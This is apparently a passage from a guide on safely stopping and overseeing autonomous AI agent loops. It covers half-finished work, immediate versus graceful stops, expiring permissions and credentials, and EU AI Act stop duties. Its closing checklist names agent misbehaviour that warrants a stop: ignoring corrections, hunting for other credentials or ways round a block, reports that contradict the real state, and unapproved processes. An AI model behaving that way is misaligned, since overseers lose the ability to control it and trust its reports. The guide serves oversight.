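If a user closes Claude Code while a `/goal` is active and later resumes the session, Claude Code restores the goal. Anthropic says the turn count, timer and spending record restart from zero, so the status display will understate the goal's total cost. To remove the goal, the user has to type `/goal clear`.

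#### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent suddenly can leave its work in a worse state than finishing or never starting would. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database by copying each one and then deleting the original. If someone kills it after 400 records, the records are split between the two databases, and one may be duplicated. If the agent had been deleting each original before writing the copy, a record might be missing from both databases.

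The harness can reduce this risk with two kinds of stop. An ordinary stop lets the current action finish and prevents the next one from starting. If the action hasn't finished after, say, 30 seconds, the harness ends the process. An agent that is deleting the wrong files needs an immediate stop, which ends the process without waiting, because finishing the current action would do more damage. For database changes, the agent can group related steps into a transaction, which the database either completes as a whole or cancels.

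Stopping an agent locally cannot recall a request that has already left the machine. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, which documents another agent program's emergency stop, lists this as a limitation. If the agent sent a payment just before the process ended, the owner should check with the bank before restarting.

For this check, the owner needs a log the agent can't edit. The researcher Kate Crawford discussed Yue's case at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Crawford wants audits that trace an agent's work from end to end and show who was responsible for a failure, so companies can't simply blame the algorithm.

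### Permission that lapses

All the methods above require someone to notice a problem and act. It is safer to let the agent run for a limited time, such as four hours, and have it stop unless a person renews its permission. The loop then ends by itself if its owner falls ill or forgets about it. Claude Code's pause after three idle check-ins works similarly, but it applies only to that kind of wake-up.

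A standing task still needs an expiry date, which might be months away. A shorter permission to run limits how long the task continues without anyone checking on it.

An agent limited to four hours can still take 1,440 actions, at one every ten seconds. At the rates in the first example, the chance that at least one of them causes irreversible harm is 76% without approval, or 13% if an approver catches 90% of harmful actions. The time limit therefore can't replace approval.

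Renewal adds no supervision if a person clicks "continue" every four hours without reading anything. The renewal request could show what the agent has changed since the last renewal, what it has spent and which checks now pass. When permission lapses, the harness should save the work and record that the run is waiting for renewal.

One way to enforce the limit is to use credentials that expire after four hours and that only a person can renew. When they expire, the agent loses access to outside services, even if the harness has crashed or a background script is still running.

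### The legal duty to allow a stop

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to include a way to stop them. An agent that sorts its owner's email would normally not count as high-risk.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no maximum time for the halt. Killing a process would interrupt the system, but the resulting state would hardly be safe if customer records were left split between two databases.

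The provider also has to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Frequent approval requests would make this harder. A recital, which explains the Act's aims, adds that where appropriate a system should have built-in limits that it can't override (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A cap fits this description if the harness enforces it, but not if it is only an instruction in a prompt.

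These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

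### Signs that a running loop should be stopped

If the harness keeps checkpoints, stopping a healthy loop costs little more than a restart. It therefore makes sense to stop the loop first and investigate afterwards when any of these signs appears:

- The agent does something that its instructions forbid, or that should have waited for approval.
- It continues as before after a person has corrected it.
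- It looks for other credentials, or for a way round a block, after the harness or a service has refused an action.
- Its reports contradict the files, the database or the mailbox, as Shapira and colleagues found in several of their cases.
- Several iterations in a row have changed nothing useful.
- It has spent much more, or taken many more actions, than successful runs of the same task.
- It has started processes or schedules that nobody approved.
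- Its log has stopped updating while its processes are still running.
- Nobody can say who owns the loop or what it is for.
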